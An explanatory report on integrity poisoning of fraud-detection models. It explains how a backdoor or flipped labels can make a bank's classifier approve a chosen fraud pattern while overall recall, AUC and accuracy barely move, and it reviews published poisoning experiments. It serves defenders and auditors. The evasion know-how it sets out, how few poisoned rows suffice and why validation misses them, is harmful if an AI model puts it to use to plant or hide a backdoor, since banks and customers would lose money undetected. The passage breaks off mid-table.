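# Integrity poisoning of fraud-detection models: how approval of a chosen pattern hides in normal overall performance, and how monitoring can find it

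## How fraud models learn, and what integrity poisoning is

Fraud detection means telling fraudulent payments, insurance claims or loan applications from genuine ones, preferably before any money moves. Banks, card companies, insurers and online shops long relied on hand-written rules, such as a cap on foreign payments per day. Many now add a machine-learning model, a program that derives rules from past cases whose outcome the firm believes it knows. The model scores each new case, and the firm acts on the score.

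A fraud model learns its rules from past cases, so anyone who can change those cases can change the rules. Integrity poisoning changes the training data, or the model itself, so that the model wrongly accepts inputs of a chosen kind and handles everything else much as before. At a bank, a poisoned model would approve fraudulent payments that have a certain combination of field values or that target a certain group of customers.

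### How widely banks use these models

The best public figures on banks' use of AI come from the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks of the euro area. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, said that more than 85% of these banks use AI in some form, counting every use from coding help to contract review. There is less data on fraud detection alone. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of banks using AI to detect fraud rose between 2023 and 2024, based on returns from 107 banks in the first year and 110 in the second.

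The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), a summary of meetings with 13 banks, allows a rough estimate of how many banks use AI for fraud detection. Ten of the 13 did, and the ECB says these ten were about 26% of all the supervised banks that reported such a use in production. That implies about 38 banks, or a little over a third of the 110, if both counts come from the same returns. The share is probably higher now, since Machado describes adoption as rising every year. Lane also named fraud detection among banks' main uses of AI in a March 2026 speech for the ECB, *AI and the euro area economy* (2026), according to Digital Watch's *AI investment reshapes euro area markets and financial systems*.

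Higher published figures measure something else. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* reports that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, code or images. The European Banking Authority, the EU agency that writes much of the detailed rulebook for banks, found that 55% of the banks it surveyed used general-purpose and agentic AI in consumer-facing processes, with the detection and notification of suspicious activity among the most common uses (EBA, 2025). Yet no bank at the ECB's workshops used generative AI for fraud detection. They used older techniques, mainly models built from decision trees, and some used neural networks.

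### One payment, from fields to a decision

When a customer pays an online shop €64 by card at 23:40 on a Tuesday, the bank receives a message with a few raw fields: the amount, the time, the shop, the card number, and perhaps the country and the device. These fields reveal little on their own, since €64 at 23:40 is ordinary for one customer and odd for another. The bank therefore uses the customer's history to compute what researchers call aggregated features, such as the number of payments in the past day, the ratio of this amount to the usual one, and whether the card has paid this shop before. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that fraud detection usually works on these features because they capture a customer's habits.

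The model turns this row of fields into a score. In gradient boosting, one of the standard techniques at the ECB's workshops, the model is a series of small decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests on the fields ("amount above €50?", "new shop?") that ends in a number. In training, the algorithm builds one tree, measures where the scores differ from the known outcomes, builds the next tree to reduce those errors, and repeats this perhaps several hundred times. For a new payment, the model adds the numbers from all the trees and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

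Suppose the €64 payment scores 0.12. The bank uses thresholds to turn scores into decisions, say 0.40 and 0.90. It approves payments below 0.40, sends those between the two to review, and declines those above 0.90, so the €64 payment goes through in a fraction of a second. Setting the thresholds is a business choice, since lower ones catch more fraud but also stop more honest customers. Banks at the workshops described the same arrangement, in which models raise alerts in real time and investigators follow them up.

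### How the payment gets its label

The payment now has a decision but no label. The label is the verdict, fraud or legitimate, that the training algorithm will later treat as the truth. It can come from the cardholder, who reports a payment she does not recognise, or from a chargeback, the procedure by which the cardholder's bank reclaims a disputed sum from the shop's bank. If the score raised an alert, an investigator may call the customer, look through the account and record a verdict.

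An investigator can settle a case within hours, but a customer may not notice a strange payment until she reads her statement, and a chargeback can take weeks or months. The time between a transaction and the report that exposes it is called the label delay. Labels can also be wrong, because some customers dispute purchases they did make and investigators make mistakes. When the bank declines a payment outright, nothing further happens to it, so unless somebody checks, the only evidence that it was fraud is the model's own score.

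Banks usually label an approved payment as legitimate unless someone reports it as fraud. Say a bank approves 10,000 payments in a month and 30 of them are frauds. By the day the bank assembles its training data, customers have reported 20. Six more will be reported later, and four never will be, because the cardholder does not check her statements or because the account holder is the fraudster. Ten frauds are therefore labeled legitimate in the training data. If the bank updates old labels before the next training run, it corrects six of them, but the other four remain mislabeled.

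Nothing in the record of those four payments sets them apart from the 9,970 genuine ones. The algorithm weights them like any other legitimate example and gives lower fraud scores to payments that resemble them. The bank is then slightly more likely to approve a similar fraud next month. If it does, no investigator will look at the payment, so only a customer's report can correct the record. *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, by Paladini, Monti and colleagues, presents a poisoning attack that uses this loop, in which a bank's own approvals carry the frauds into its training data.

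Spending habits and fraud both change, so a bank has to retrain its model from time to time on newer data. It is hard to decide how long to wait for fraud reports before using the data. Most of the fraud in last week's data has not been reported yet. After a year nearly all of it has been, but by then the data describe old habits. Singh and colleagues report that none of the 13 banks at the workshops lets a model keep learning by itself after deployment. At these banks, anything a model learns from new data therefore arrives in a new version, which the bank can examine before it goes live.

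### The measures

Before release, a bank runs the model on a test set, which consists of labelled payments kept out of training. Suppose the set has 20 known frauds and 980 legitimate payments, and none carries an attacker's pattern. The model flags 40 of these 1,000 payments, meaning it declines them or sends them to review. Of those 40, 16 are frauds and 24 are legitimate. The first four rows of the table use these counts.

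| Measure | What it is | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of known frauds that the model flags | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Precision | share of flags that are frauds | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| False positive rate | share of legitimate payments that the model flags | 24 of 980 | 2.4% |
| Clean accuracy | share of correct decisions on payments without the pattern | 972 of 1,000 | 97.2% |
| AUC | probability that a random fraud scores higher than a random legitimate payment | 5 of 6 pairs | 0.83 |
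| Attack success rate | share of test inputs with the pattern that get the attacker's label | 47 of 50 | 94% |

AUC (short for "area under the curve") depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold. Suppose two frauds score 0.9 and 0.4, and three legitimate payments score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each fraud with each legitimate payment gives six pairs. The fraud at 0.9 scores higher than all three legitimate payments and the fraud at 0.4 scores higher than two, so the AUC is five out of six, or 0.83. A model that scored at random would average 0.5, and one that scored every fraud above every legitimate payment would reach 1.

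Measuring the attack success rate requires a separate test set of frauds that carry the pattern. In this example, the altered model approves 47 of 50 such frauds, or 94%. That rate should be compared with a clean model's rate on the same frauds. A clean model with a recall of 80% might approve ten of the 50, or 20%, in which case the alteration accounts only for the increase from 20% to 94%.

Because recall is calculated from the labels, it counts only known frauds. If the test set also contains five frauds that the model approved and nobody reported, the true recall is 16 of 25, or 64%, but the bank's figure stays at 80%. Those five also raise the measured accuracy, because they count as correct approvals.

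### Integrity, availability and evasion

Security specialists customarily sort attacks by which of three properties they damage. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, 2024), a study of insurance models, applies these properties to machine learning. Confidentiality fails when an outsider extracts sensitive information, such as details about people in the training data. Integrity fails when the model misclassifies malicious inputs, so that a fraudulent claim gets paid. Availability fails when the model misclassifies so many regular inputs that normal operation suffers.

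Poisoning can target a model's availability or its integrity. Availability poisoning changes the training data so that the model performs badly in general. A bank's recall might fall from 80% to 50% and its false positive rate rise from 2% to 12%, blocking more honest customers' payments. This does real damage, but it shows up in the first test report. Integrity poisoning aims to cause a narrow error and leave the rest of the model's behavior unchanged. Kühlem and colleagues observe that a backdoor can escape notice more easily than other data poisoning because, ideally, it does not affect general performance.

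Evasion also attacks integrity, but it changes only the transaction and leaves the model as it was. The fraudster shapes a payment so that the existing model classifies it as normal, for example by copying the victim's habits. Lunghi and colleagues describe a crude version in which a criminal with many stolen cards tries payment after payment and watches which ones pass.

In principle, evasion can be told apart from poisoning by running the suspicious payment through a model trained on clean data. If that model also approves the payment, the fraudster has found a weakness that was already there, which is evasion. If the clean model flags the payment but the live model approves it, something has changed what the live model learned. The remedies differ because retraining on clean data removes a poisoned rule but does not by itself fix a weakness that honest data left open. In practice the two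 can overlap, because a successful evasion that nobody reports becomes a training example.

### A backdoor in symbols

The most studied form of integrity poisoning is the backdoor, a learned link between a chosen pattern and a chosen output that stays inactive when the pattern is absent. Write *f* for the clean model and *g* for the altered one. Each takes a payment *x* and returns "approve" or "flag". Write *T(x)* for the same payment with the pattern placed in its fields. A perfect backdoor meets two conditions:

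1. *g(x) = f(x)* for every ordinary payment *x*, that is, every payment without the pattern.
2. *g(T(x))* = approve for every fraud *x*.

Real models meet them only approximately, so the useful version has two small error rates, ε and δ:

1. Pr[*g(x) ≠ f(x)*] ≤ ε, for *x* drawn at random from ordinary payments.
2. Pr[*g(T(x))* = approve] ≥ 1 − δ, for *x* drawn at random from frauds.

The probability in the second condition is the attack success rate. The first condition limits how much clean accuracy can change. If ε is 0.002, the two models differ on about two ordinary payments in 1,000, and clean accuracy can fall from 97.2% to 97.0% at worst, a drop that would look like chance variation.

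But equal accuracy does not prove equal behaviour. Two models that each make 28 errors on the same 1,000 payments both score 97.2%, yet if they err on different payments, they disagree on 56. Comparing two models decision by decision is therefore a stricter test than comparing their accuracy. It is also harder to interpret, because a bank seldom has a certified clean *f* to compare with *g*. It has last quarter's model, and retraining was meant to change some of that model's decisions. The second condition is even harder to check, since a tester who does not know *T* does not know which payments to try.

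The definition should also require that *f(T(x))* = flag for a good share of frauds, which restates the baseline from the table. Without this requirement, if the clean model already approved most frauds with the pattern, *g* would satisfy both conditions without any tampering.

Some integrity poisoning works without an inserted pattern. In these attacks, which Kühlem and colleagues call triggerless, the model misjudges a particular case or group of cases without any change to them. In symbols, a set *S* replaces *T*, and the second condition becomes *g(x)* = approve for frauds *x* in *S*. The set might be all payments from certain customers' accounts. The affected payments contain nothing foreign that the bank could find by checking their fields.

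### Who could alter what a model learns

Customers and merchants have limited influence on a fraud model through their transactions. They choose the raw fields of their own payments, such as the amount, recipient and time, but the bank computes the aggregated features from past behaviour and assigns the labels. Paladini and colleagues treat the bank's control of the labels as a firm limit. An outside attacker cannot label a fraud as legitimate, and can only bring about payments that the bank itself will label that way.

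An insider has the access that the customer lacks. Investigators enter verdicts, data engineers join fraud reports to payment records, and other staff may be able to edit the training table. Any of them could cause a fraud to be labelled legitimate, or add rows, without making a payment. Kühlem and colleagues note that training data should be well protected in a real firm, which makes direct changes difficult. That protection works mainly against people who don't already have access.

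A supplier can deliver altered data or an altered model. A supplier of finished models does not need to touch the bank's data, because it can insert a backdoor directly into the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. Of the ten banks that discussed fraud detection with the ECB, seven had built their models in house, two used a partnership with an outside firm and one reported another arrangement. Building models in house reduces the risk from suppliers but does not remove it, since many of these banks also use outside risk engines, outside data or open-source libraries.

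Researchers disagree about how serious the customer's route is. Lunghi and colleagues argue that a fraud model's training set is generally not available online, and that even many fraudsters working in parallel would find it extremely hard to inject enough transactions to matter among the masses that a production system handles every day. They therefore concentrate on evasion. Their argument looks strong for availability poisoning, because the added rows would have to outweigh millions of genuine ones. It is weaker for integrity poisoning, where the added rows need only outweigh the comparatively few that resemble them. Paladini and colleagues, for example, describe their attack as degrading the model only for the customers whose accounts the attacker is using. Volume is also no obstacle to an insider or a supplier, who can access the labels or the model directly.

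## How a failure on one pattern disappears in overall metrics

When a bank tests a fraud model, it averages the results over thousands of known frauds, and an attacker's pattern may occur in only a few dozen of them. The smaller that share, the less the average falls when the model misses them.

A bank tests a new model on a validation set of 10 million labelled transactions, of which 10,000 are frauds. A clean model flags 8,000 of the frauds, so its recall is 80%. It also stops 20,000 legitimate payments, and its AUC is 0.97. Fifty of the frauds carry an attacker's pattern, and the clean model flags 40 of them, which is also 80%. An altered model approves all 50 and makes the same decisions as the clean model on every other transaction.

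### Recall, accuracy and precision

Call the pattern's share of all frauds *q*. Here it is 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5%. Overall recall is a weighted average:

recall = (1 − *q*) × recall elsewhere + *q* × recall on the pattern

For the altered model, this gives an overall recall of 0.995 × 80% + 0.005 × 0% = 79.6%. Recall on the pattern falls from 80% to zero, but overall recall falls by only 0.4 points because the pattern has a weight of 0.5%.

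Accuracy falls far less, from 99.7800% to 99.7796%, because the clean model makes 22,000 errors and the altered one makes 22,040. Accuracy is a poor measure of fraud detection in any case, since a bank that approved all 10 million payments would score 99.9%, higher than either model. Precision falls from 28.6% to 28.5%. The false positive rate stays the same because it counts only legitimate payments. It could fall slightly if the backdoor also lets through some legitimate payments that carry the pattern and that the clean model used to stop.

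The same dilution also affects improvements. In *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026), a detection mode aimed at fraud rings raised the share of ring fraud caught from 52.3% to 56.7%, or from 157 transactions to 170. Overall recall rose only from 28.1% to 28.6%.

Researchers in medical imaging call a related problem hidden stratification. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) gives the example of a model that performs well overall yet consistently labels a rare and critical kind of lesion as benign. This can happen without an attacker, so a weak spot in a fraud model does not prove tampering. An auditor can look for such groups by reading through the model's errors, but according to *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), this depends on how well the auditor can recognise what the errors have in common.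 In the constructed example, an auditor would have to pick out 50 payments among 2,040 missed frauds.

### Whether 0.4 points is more than chance

The 10,000 frauds are a sample, and another 10,000 would give a slightly different recall. The standard error measures how much recall varies between such samples. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent cases, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula for tests of language models, and it applies equally here. With a recall of 80% and 10,000 frauds, the standard error is 0.4 points, which equals the fall caused by the backdoor. If the model's true recall were still 80%, about one sample in six would give a recall of 79.6% or less.

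The bank does not know the true recall, so it compares this quarter's estimate with last quarter's, and both contain sampling error. The standard error of the difference is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or 0.57 points. Analysts usually treat a difference as real only if it exceeds about two standard errors. This fall is 0.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in four.

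Miller advises running both models on the same cases and comparing their results case by case, which removes much of the noise from the choice of cases. If the bank had the clean model and ran it alongside the altered one, their decisions would differ on 40 frauds, all in the same direction. The standard error of the paired difference would be 0.06 points, so the 0.4-point fall would be easy to detect.

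But the bank usually has only last quarter's model to compare with. Suppose that, without the backdoor, the retrained model would catch 300 frauds that the old model missed and miss 300 that the old model caught. With the backdoor, it misses 340 instead of 300. The standard error of the paired difference rises to 0.25 points, and the net fall of 40 frauds is 1.6 standard errors, again below the usual limit.

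### AUC mixes in the same way

AUC compares every fraud with every legitimate payment. Because each fraud meets the same 9.99 million legitimate payments, frauds with the pattern account for a share *q* of all the pairs. The formula therefore has the same form as the one for recall:

AUC = (1 − *q*) × AUC elsewhere + *q* × AUC on the pattern

"AUC on the pattern" is the probability that a random fraud with the pattern scores higher than a random legitimate payment. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove a more general result. They divide both frauds and legitimate payments into groups and show that overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for every pairing of a fraud group with a legitimate group, weighted by each pairing's share of all fraud-legitimate payment pairs. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*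 (2022), a study of label bias in clinical models, derives the same result for two groups from the law of total probability.

If the altered model gives frauds with the pattern the median score of legitimate payments, each outranks half of those payments, so the AUC on the pattern is 0.5. Overall AUC falls by 0.0024, to about 0.9677 (0.995 × 0.97 + 0.005 × 0.5).

Hanley and McNeil's standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.0012 for the original AUC. (The same method gave 0.047 in *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a medical study with 193 patients and an expected AUC of 0.75.) The fall in AUC is about two standard errors of a single measurement, or 1.4 standard errors of the difference between two quarters. AUC is more sensitive than recall here, but not sensitive enough to be conclusive. The formula also assumes independent cases and, according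 to *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, may understate the uncertainty when one class is much rarer than the other, as fraud is.

Confirming a small difference in AUC takes a lot of data. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated that detecting a difference of 0.02 with 80% probability requires between 909 and 3,709 cases per group, starting from an AUC of 0.80. The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a fall of 0.0024 would take about 70 times as many under the same assumptions, although a higher starting AUC reduces the requirement.

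Overall AUC does not have to fall. The clean model flags about 0.2% of legitimate payments, so a fraud just below the threshold still scores higher than almost all legitimate payments. If all 50 frauds with the pattern score higher than 99% of legitimate payments, the bank approves them all, but the AUC on the pattern is 0.99 and overall AUC rises slightly, from 0.9700 to 0.9701.

Sudjianto and Liu also give an example of larger local weaknesses that no attacker caused. They trained a gradient-boosting model on 200,000 synthetic card transactions, 1.83% of them fraudulent, and measured an AUC of 0.771 on the test data. When they split the data into clusters of similar transactions, a few clusters had AUCs near or above 0.80, but three had AUCs below 0.60, not far from the 0.50 expected from random scoring.

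### How common the pattern must be before the fall shows

The next table varies *q* and keeps the rest of the constructed example unchanged. Frauds that carry the pattern score like median legitimate payments. The table gives each drop in recall or AUC as a multiple of the standard error of the difference between two independent test periods, which is 0.57 points for recall and 0.0017 for AUC.

| Share *q* | Frauds with the pattern | Recall | Fall in recall, in standard errors | AUC | Fall in AUC, in standard errors |
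|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 79.92% | 0.1 | 0.9695 | 0.3 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 79.6% | 0.7 | 0.9677 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 100 | 79.2% | 1.4 | 0.9653 | 2.8 |
| 2% | 200 | 78.4% | 2.8 | 0.9606 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 500 | 76.0% | 7.1 | 0.9465 | 13.9 |

The fall in recall exceeds two standard errors when the pattern makes up more than about 1.4% of frauds, or 140 frauds. At that share, the bank has only a 50% chance of noticing the fall, because sampling error is as likely to hide part of it as to exaggerate it. The chance reaches 80% at a share of about 2%.

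These figures overstate how precisely the bank can measure recall, because they treat the 10,000 frauds as independent. Frauds often come in runs, such as when one criminal tries several stolen cards the same way in one evening, and a model tends to catch or miss the whole run. If the 10,000 frauds were 2,000 runs of five, each wholly caught or wholly missed, the data would contain only 2,000 independent observations, and the standard error of recall would be 0.9 points instead of 0.4. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping made the standard error up to three times as large in reading tests for language models, where many questions share one text. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (Wu, 2026) handles the problem by resampling whole calendar days, because transactions on the same day are correlated.

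Many test sets are also smaller. Wu's synthetic card data contain 258 to 592 frauds a month, so a recall of 80% has a standard error of 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. For real payments, the EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) counts about 17 million frauds among 111 billion card payments in 2024, which is 0.015%, or about 1,500 in every 10 million. This count covers only executed payments, so it leaves out frauds that banks stopped in time. If the 1,500 were the 20% of frauds that models missed, the total would be 7,500, close to the constructed example.

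Payments also change with the calendar. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) measured how much Belgian card transactions differed from one day to another between March and May 2015. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) explains the method, which is to train a classifier to tell two days apart. The better it does so, the more the days differ. The days fell into groups: weekdays, Sundays with public holidays, and Fridays with Saturdays. The same model can therefore have different recall on two test periods with different numbers of holidays.

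Changes in fraud itself can also lower recall. According to the EBA and ECB, criminals manipulated the victim into paying in 55% of fraudulent credit transfers in 2023 and in 71% in 2024. Suppose a model catches 75% of such frauds and 85% of the rest. By the mixture formula, its recall would fall from 79.5% to 77.9% between the two years, even though the model had not changed. That fall of 1.6 points is four times the effect of the backdoor. Wu's study measured how much each field contributed to the scores of a fixed model, and found that these contributions changed almost five times as much from month to month for frauds as for transactions overall.

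Late reports also change recall. If customers report another 200 missed frauds after the bank has calculated its recall of 80%, recall for the same period and the same model drops to 78.4%. An analyst who sees recall fall by half a point therefore has several ordinary explanations, and one of them will usually be right.

### Validation data without the pattern

The table assumes that the validation data contain frauds with the pattern. If they contain none, *q* is zero and recall stays at exactly 80%. AUC, accuracy and every other measure also stay the same, provided the altered model scores all other payments as the clean one does. Ten times as much data of the same kind would not reveal the change, because the two models would still score all of it identically.

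A test set may contain no fraud that carries the pattern, because a bank tests its model on past payments and the attacker may not have used the pattern yet. A small test set may also miss such fraud by chance. If 0.5% of frauds carry the pattern and the test set holds 200 frauds, the probability that none of them carries it is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. Splitting the data into groups does not solve the problem by itself. Sudjianto and Liu could not calculate an AUC for two of the clusters in their fraud data because those clusters contained no fraud.

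Poisoned rows in the test data hide the failure further. Some banks may randomly split one table of past payments into training and test data. If an attacker has added frauds labeled "legitimate" to that table, some of them land in the test data with the same false label. When the altered model approves them, the test counts each approval as correct.

### Frauds that nobody reports

False labels of this kind also arise without access to the table. Suppose the 50 frauds with the pattern take place during the test period, but no customer reports them. The bank then knows of only 9,950 of the 10,000 frauds. The altered model flags 7,960 of the known frauds, so measured recall is exactly 80%. True recall is still 79.6%, but the bank cannot calculate it because the denominator, its count of known frauds, omits those 50. If customers report ten of the 50, measured recall is 79.92%, and the measured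 fall is a fifth of the real one.

Comparing the two models on these labels would mislead the bank further. The clean model flags 40 of the unreported frauds, but the test counts these flags as false positives because the data list the payments as legitimate. Both models have a measured recall of 80%, but the altered model has 20,000 false positives and a precision of 28.47%, while the clean model has 20,040 and 28.43%. A bank choosing on these figures would pick the altered model. In live operation, an investigator might have followed up the 40 flags and corrected the labels, but a test on past data doesn't include that step.

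Large-scale unreported fraud is well documented. In 2010, the US Federal Trade Commission obtained a court order against a scheme that had placed more than $10 million in bogus charges on over a million people's cards. Each charge was $10 or less, and most victims either did not notice it or did not dispute such a small amount. ITBusiness.ca's *Millions plundered from unsuspecting consumers in online credit card fraud* reports that 1.35 million cards were charged and only 78,724 charges were noticed, so about 94% went uncontested. A bank that labelled transactions from customers' reports would have recorded nearly all of these frauds as genuine purchases.

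In a more recent case, Eurojust (2025), the EU agency that coordinates cross-border prosecutions, reported 18 arrests over a fraud of at least €300 million that used false online subscriptions and was allegedly committed between 2016 and 2021. The suspects kept monthly charges low and gave them obscure descriptions to avoid making cardholders suspicious. The authorities did not report a poisoned model in either case. The cases show only that a group of frauds can go without fraud labels for years.

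### Counting money instead of payments

Wu points out that the usual measures ignore amounts, so missing a $5 fraud counts as much as missing a $5,000 one. Value-weighted recall, which Wu calls dollar recall, is the share of fraudulent money that the model catches. It follows the same mixture formula, with *q* as the pattern's share of the fraudulent money.

Suppose the 50 frauds with the pattern are worth €5,000 each and the other 9,950 are worth €200 each. The 50 then account for €250,000 of the €2.24 million total, or 11%. The clean model catches 80% of fraud by value. The altered model catches 80% of the €1.99 million outside the pattern and nothing inside it, which is 71% of the total. With these amounts the standard error is about 0.7 points, so the nine-point fall is far too large to be due to chance.

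The result depends on the gap between €5,000 and €200. If each of the 50 frauds is worth €20, value-weighted recall falls only from 80% to 79.96%, a tenth of the fall in ordinary recall. The result also depends on the kind of payment, since the EBA and ECB put the average fraud in 2024 at €76 for cards and €2,155 for credit transfers. If the other frauds were transfers of that average size, the 50 frauds of €5,000 would make up a little over 1% of the total fraud value, and value-weighted recall would fall to about 79.1%.

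Weighting false positives more heavily than missed frauds can hide the failure further. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* uses a cost function in which one false positive counts as much as 13 missed frauds, on the grounds that wrongly declined customers may take their business elsewhere. With that weighting, the 40 extra misses in the constructed example count about as much as three extra false positives.

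Value-weighted recall can also change for harmless reasons. Using real online card payments, Wu ranked alerts by score times amount instead of score alone and changed nothing else. The share of fraudulent money caught in the top-ranked 1% of transactions rose from 19% to 38%, while average precision, a ranking measure that counts transactions, fell from 0.55 to 0.31. A bank that changes how it orders its alerts therefore has to recalculate the old figures before comparing them with new ones.

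Weighting by money does not help detect a failure on frauds that nobody reports. If the 50 frauds of €5,000 are never labelled as fraud, the bank sees €1.99 million of fraud, of which the model catches 80%. Customers are more likely to notice a missing €5,000 than a missing €20, so large frauds should be labelled more often, though not always.

Counting both payments and money limits how much reported fraud a backdoor can hide. An attacker taking the same €250,000 in €20 payments would need 12,500 of them, more than all the other frauds combined. If customers reported them, ordinary recall would fall from 80% to about 35%.

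## An online shop, card payments and motor-insurance claims: tests on small fraud models

The constructed example assumed that an altered model fails on one pattern and behaves normally everywhere else. Several teams have tested whether training on false rows produces such a model. They used small public or artificial datasets, on which models can be retrained quickly.

### An online shop: 200 points with two features

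F-Secure's *Data poisoning in action*, by Samuel Marchal, describes an experiment better known from its 2021 press version, Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms*. In it, a shop's model predicts whether a customer will pay for an order. The label depends on whether the customer pays, so an outsider has more control over it than over a bank's verdict on a payment.

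Marchal used 200 data points in two classes instead of real orders, and gave each point two features so that he could plot them. He trained a logistic regression, which separates the classes with a straight line, and a support vector machine (SVM) of a type that can draw a curved boundary. Their test accuracies were 91.5% and 95%.

For the targeted attack, Marchal picked one point and added false points to the training data until the model put it in the wrong class. This took 21 added points for the logistic regression and 12 for the SVM, or 9.5% and 5.7% of the enlarged training sets. A general attack lowered the accuracy of the logistic regression to 53%, little better than a coin toss, and that of the SVM to 81.5%. Help Net Security says the general attack used 100 added points for each model, a third of the enlarged set. (The press version also calls the first model a linear regression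 and gives its final accuracy as 56%.)

The experiment probably just stopped at 100 points, rather than finding the minimum the attack needed, because the same number left the two models with very different accuracies. The comparison with 12 and 21 is therefore loose, but a simple example shows why a local change takes fewer points. Suppose a model classifies each case by the majority label among nearby training points, and the 200 points form 20 neighbourhoods of ten. An attacker needs eleven false points to outnumber the genuine ones in one neighbourhood, and 110 to do the same in half of the neighbourhoods.

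Of Marchal's two models, the SVM comes closer to this kind of vote counting, though neither counts votes. According to F-Secure, the SVM's flexible boundary can bend to make exceptions for a few anomalies. An attacker needs more false points to change a logistic regression, because its whole line has to move and many genuine points hold it in place. F-Secure concludes that simple models are more vulnerable to general attacks and complex models to targeted ones.

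Later work shows that using a simple model does not reliably protect against backdoors. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, proved that adding one row to the training data can be enough to put a backdoor into a linear model. In their test on phishing-website data, the altered model gave the attacker's label to every test case with the pattern, while the clean model gave it to 0.02% of them. Accuracy on ordinary cases fell only from 92.47% to 92.37%. On spam data, accuracy fell by about one point. Marchal's attack was harder to carry out because it could alter only the training data and left the target point unchanged.

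The F-Secure experiment is weak evidence that a targeted attack stays hidden. F-Secure defines such an attack as one that preserves accuracy on all other inputs, but does not report overall accuracy with the 12 or 21 points in place. The attack changed the result for only one target point, so the experiment gives no success rate for a whole class of orders. The method also relied on knowledge of the training data and the model, although F-Secure says approximations can suffice.

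### Card payments: backdoors and flipped labels

*A Comparative Analysis of Backdoor and Label-Flipping Attacks* (Fashoto, Olamijuwon and colleagues, 2025) used a public dataset of real card payments made in September 2013. The dataset contains 284,315 legitimate payments and 492 frauds, according to *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025).

The team compared a backdoor with two kinds of label flipping, in which the attacker changes labels and leaves the other fields alone. The labels to flip were chosen either at random or strategically. For each attack, the team poisoned 5% of the fraudulent training rows and 15% of the legitimate ones. It then trained random forest, AdaBoost and XGBoost models, which all combine many decision trees.

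The results are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and random scoring on the original data would give about 0.002, the share of frauds in that data. The random forest scored 0.89 after backdoor poisoning, which Fashoto and colleagues call the highest robustness in the comparison. AdaBoost scored lowest, at 0.62 after strategic label flipping, which was the most damaging attack overall.

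An AUPRC of 0.89 does not show that the random forest resisted the backdoor, because the test data may have contained few or no frauds with the pattern. An attack success rate is needed to show resistance, but the study's abstract does not report one. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), which compared the same two types of attack on images, tested for resistance with a second test set whose inputs carried the pattern.

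The scores of 0.89 and 0.62 also come from different models under different attacks, so the gap between them combines two effects. How much of the gap is due to the attack depends on each model's score on clean data.

The amount of poison was also far more than a customer could add. If three-quarters of the data went into training, 15% of the legitimate rows would be about 32,000 payments. Flipping their labels would give the training data about 90 payments falsely labelled as fraud for every real fraud. A bank would notice the jump in its fraud count before training the model.

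That calculation assumes that the team flipped the labels before it balanced the two classes. To balance them, Fashoto and colleagues used SMOTE, a method that creates artificial frauds by picking points between a real fraud and its nearest neighbours among the other frauds. SMOTE can make results look better than they are if researchers apply it before they separate training data from test data, because some artificial test frauds then lie between frauds the model has already seen. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) calls this ordering the most common fault in research on card fraud and deliberately reproduces it to show its effect. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a dataset on customers who leave a phone company, found that SMOTE inflated the results, while giving the rarer class more weight in the same faulty order did not.

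A balanced test set also inflates precision, even when the split is sound. Suppose a model catches 80% of frauds and flags 1% of legitimate payments. On a test set with 71,079 payments of each class, the size used in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, its precision is 98.8%. With the same number of legitimate payments but only 123 frauds, as a quarter of the original data would contain, its precision is 12%. Readers of a poisoning study that reports only the first figure learn little about how many false alarms investigators would face.

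Other tests of label flipping support the AdaBoost result. Kure and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, trained a random forest to detect fraudulent insurance claims. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI security in finance, reports that flipping 5% of the labels cut the model's recall from 88% to 47%. This is availability poisoning, and any routine test would reveal the 41-point drop.

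The size of that fall may be specific to the data. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), which did not use fraud data, found that a random forest lost accuracy gradually, almost in proportion to the share of flipped labels. But that result is for accuracy, which is a poor guide to recall on a rare class.

### Health and motor claims: one attack, two outcomes

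Kühlem and colleagues, most of whom work at the German insurer Debeka, measured the effect on the pattern and on overall performance separately. They trained a gradient-boosted tree model and a neural network on each of two public datasets. The first dataset concerns health insurance, and its models predict how much a customer will claim. The second contains 15,420 motor claims, 923 of them fraudulent, and its models flag suspected fraud.

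For each dataset, the team designed three patterns and added rows containing them. It first added identical copies of one row, then rows that shared the pattern but differed in other fields. It also ran 20 new variants of the case through each altered model to test whether the model had learned the pattern and not just the added row.

| | Health claims | Motor claims |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict the amount claimed | Flag fraud |
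| Training rows before the attack | 11,123 | 12,335 |
| Rows added | Up to 30 | Up to 1,000 |
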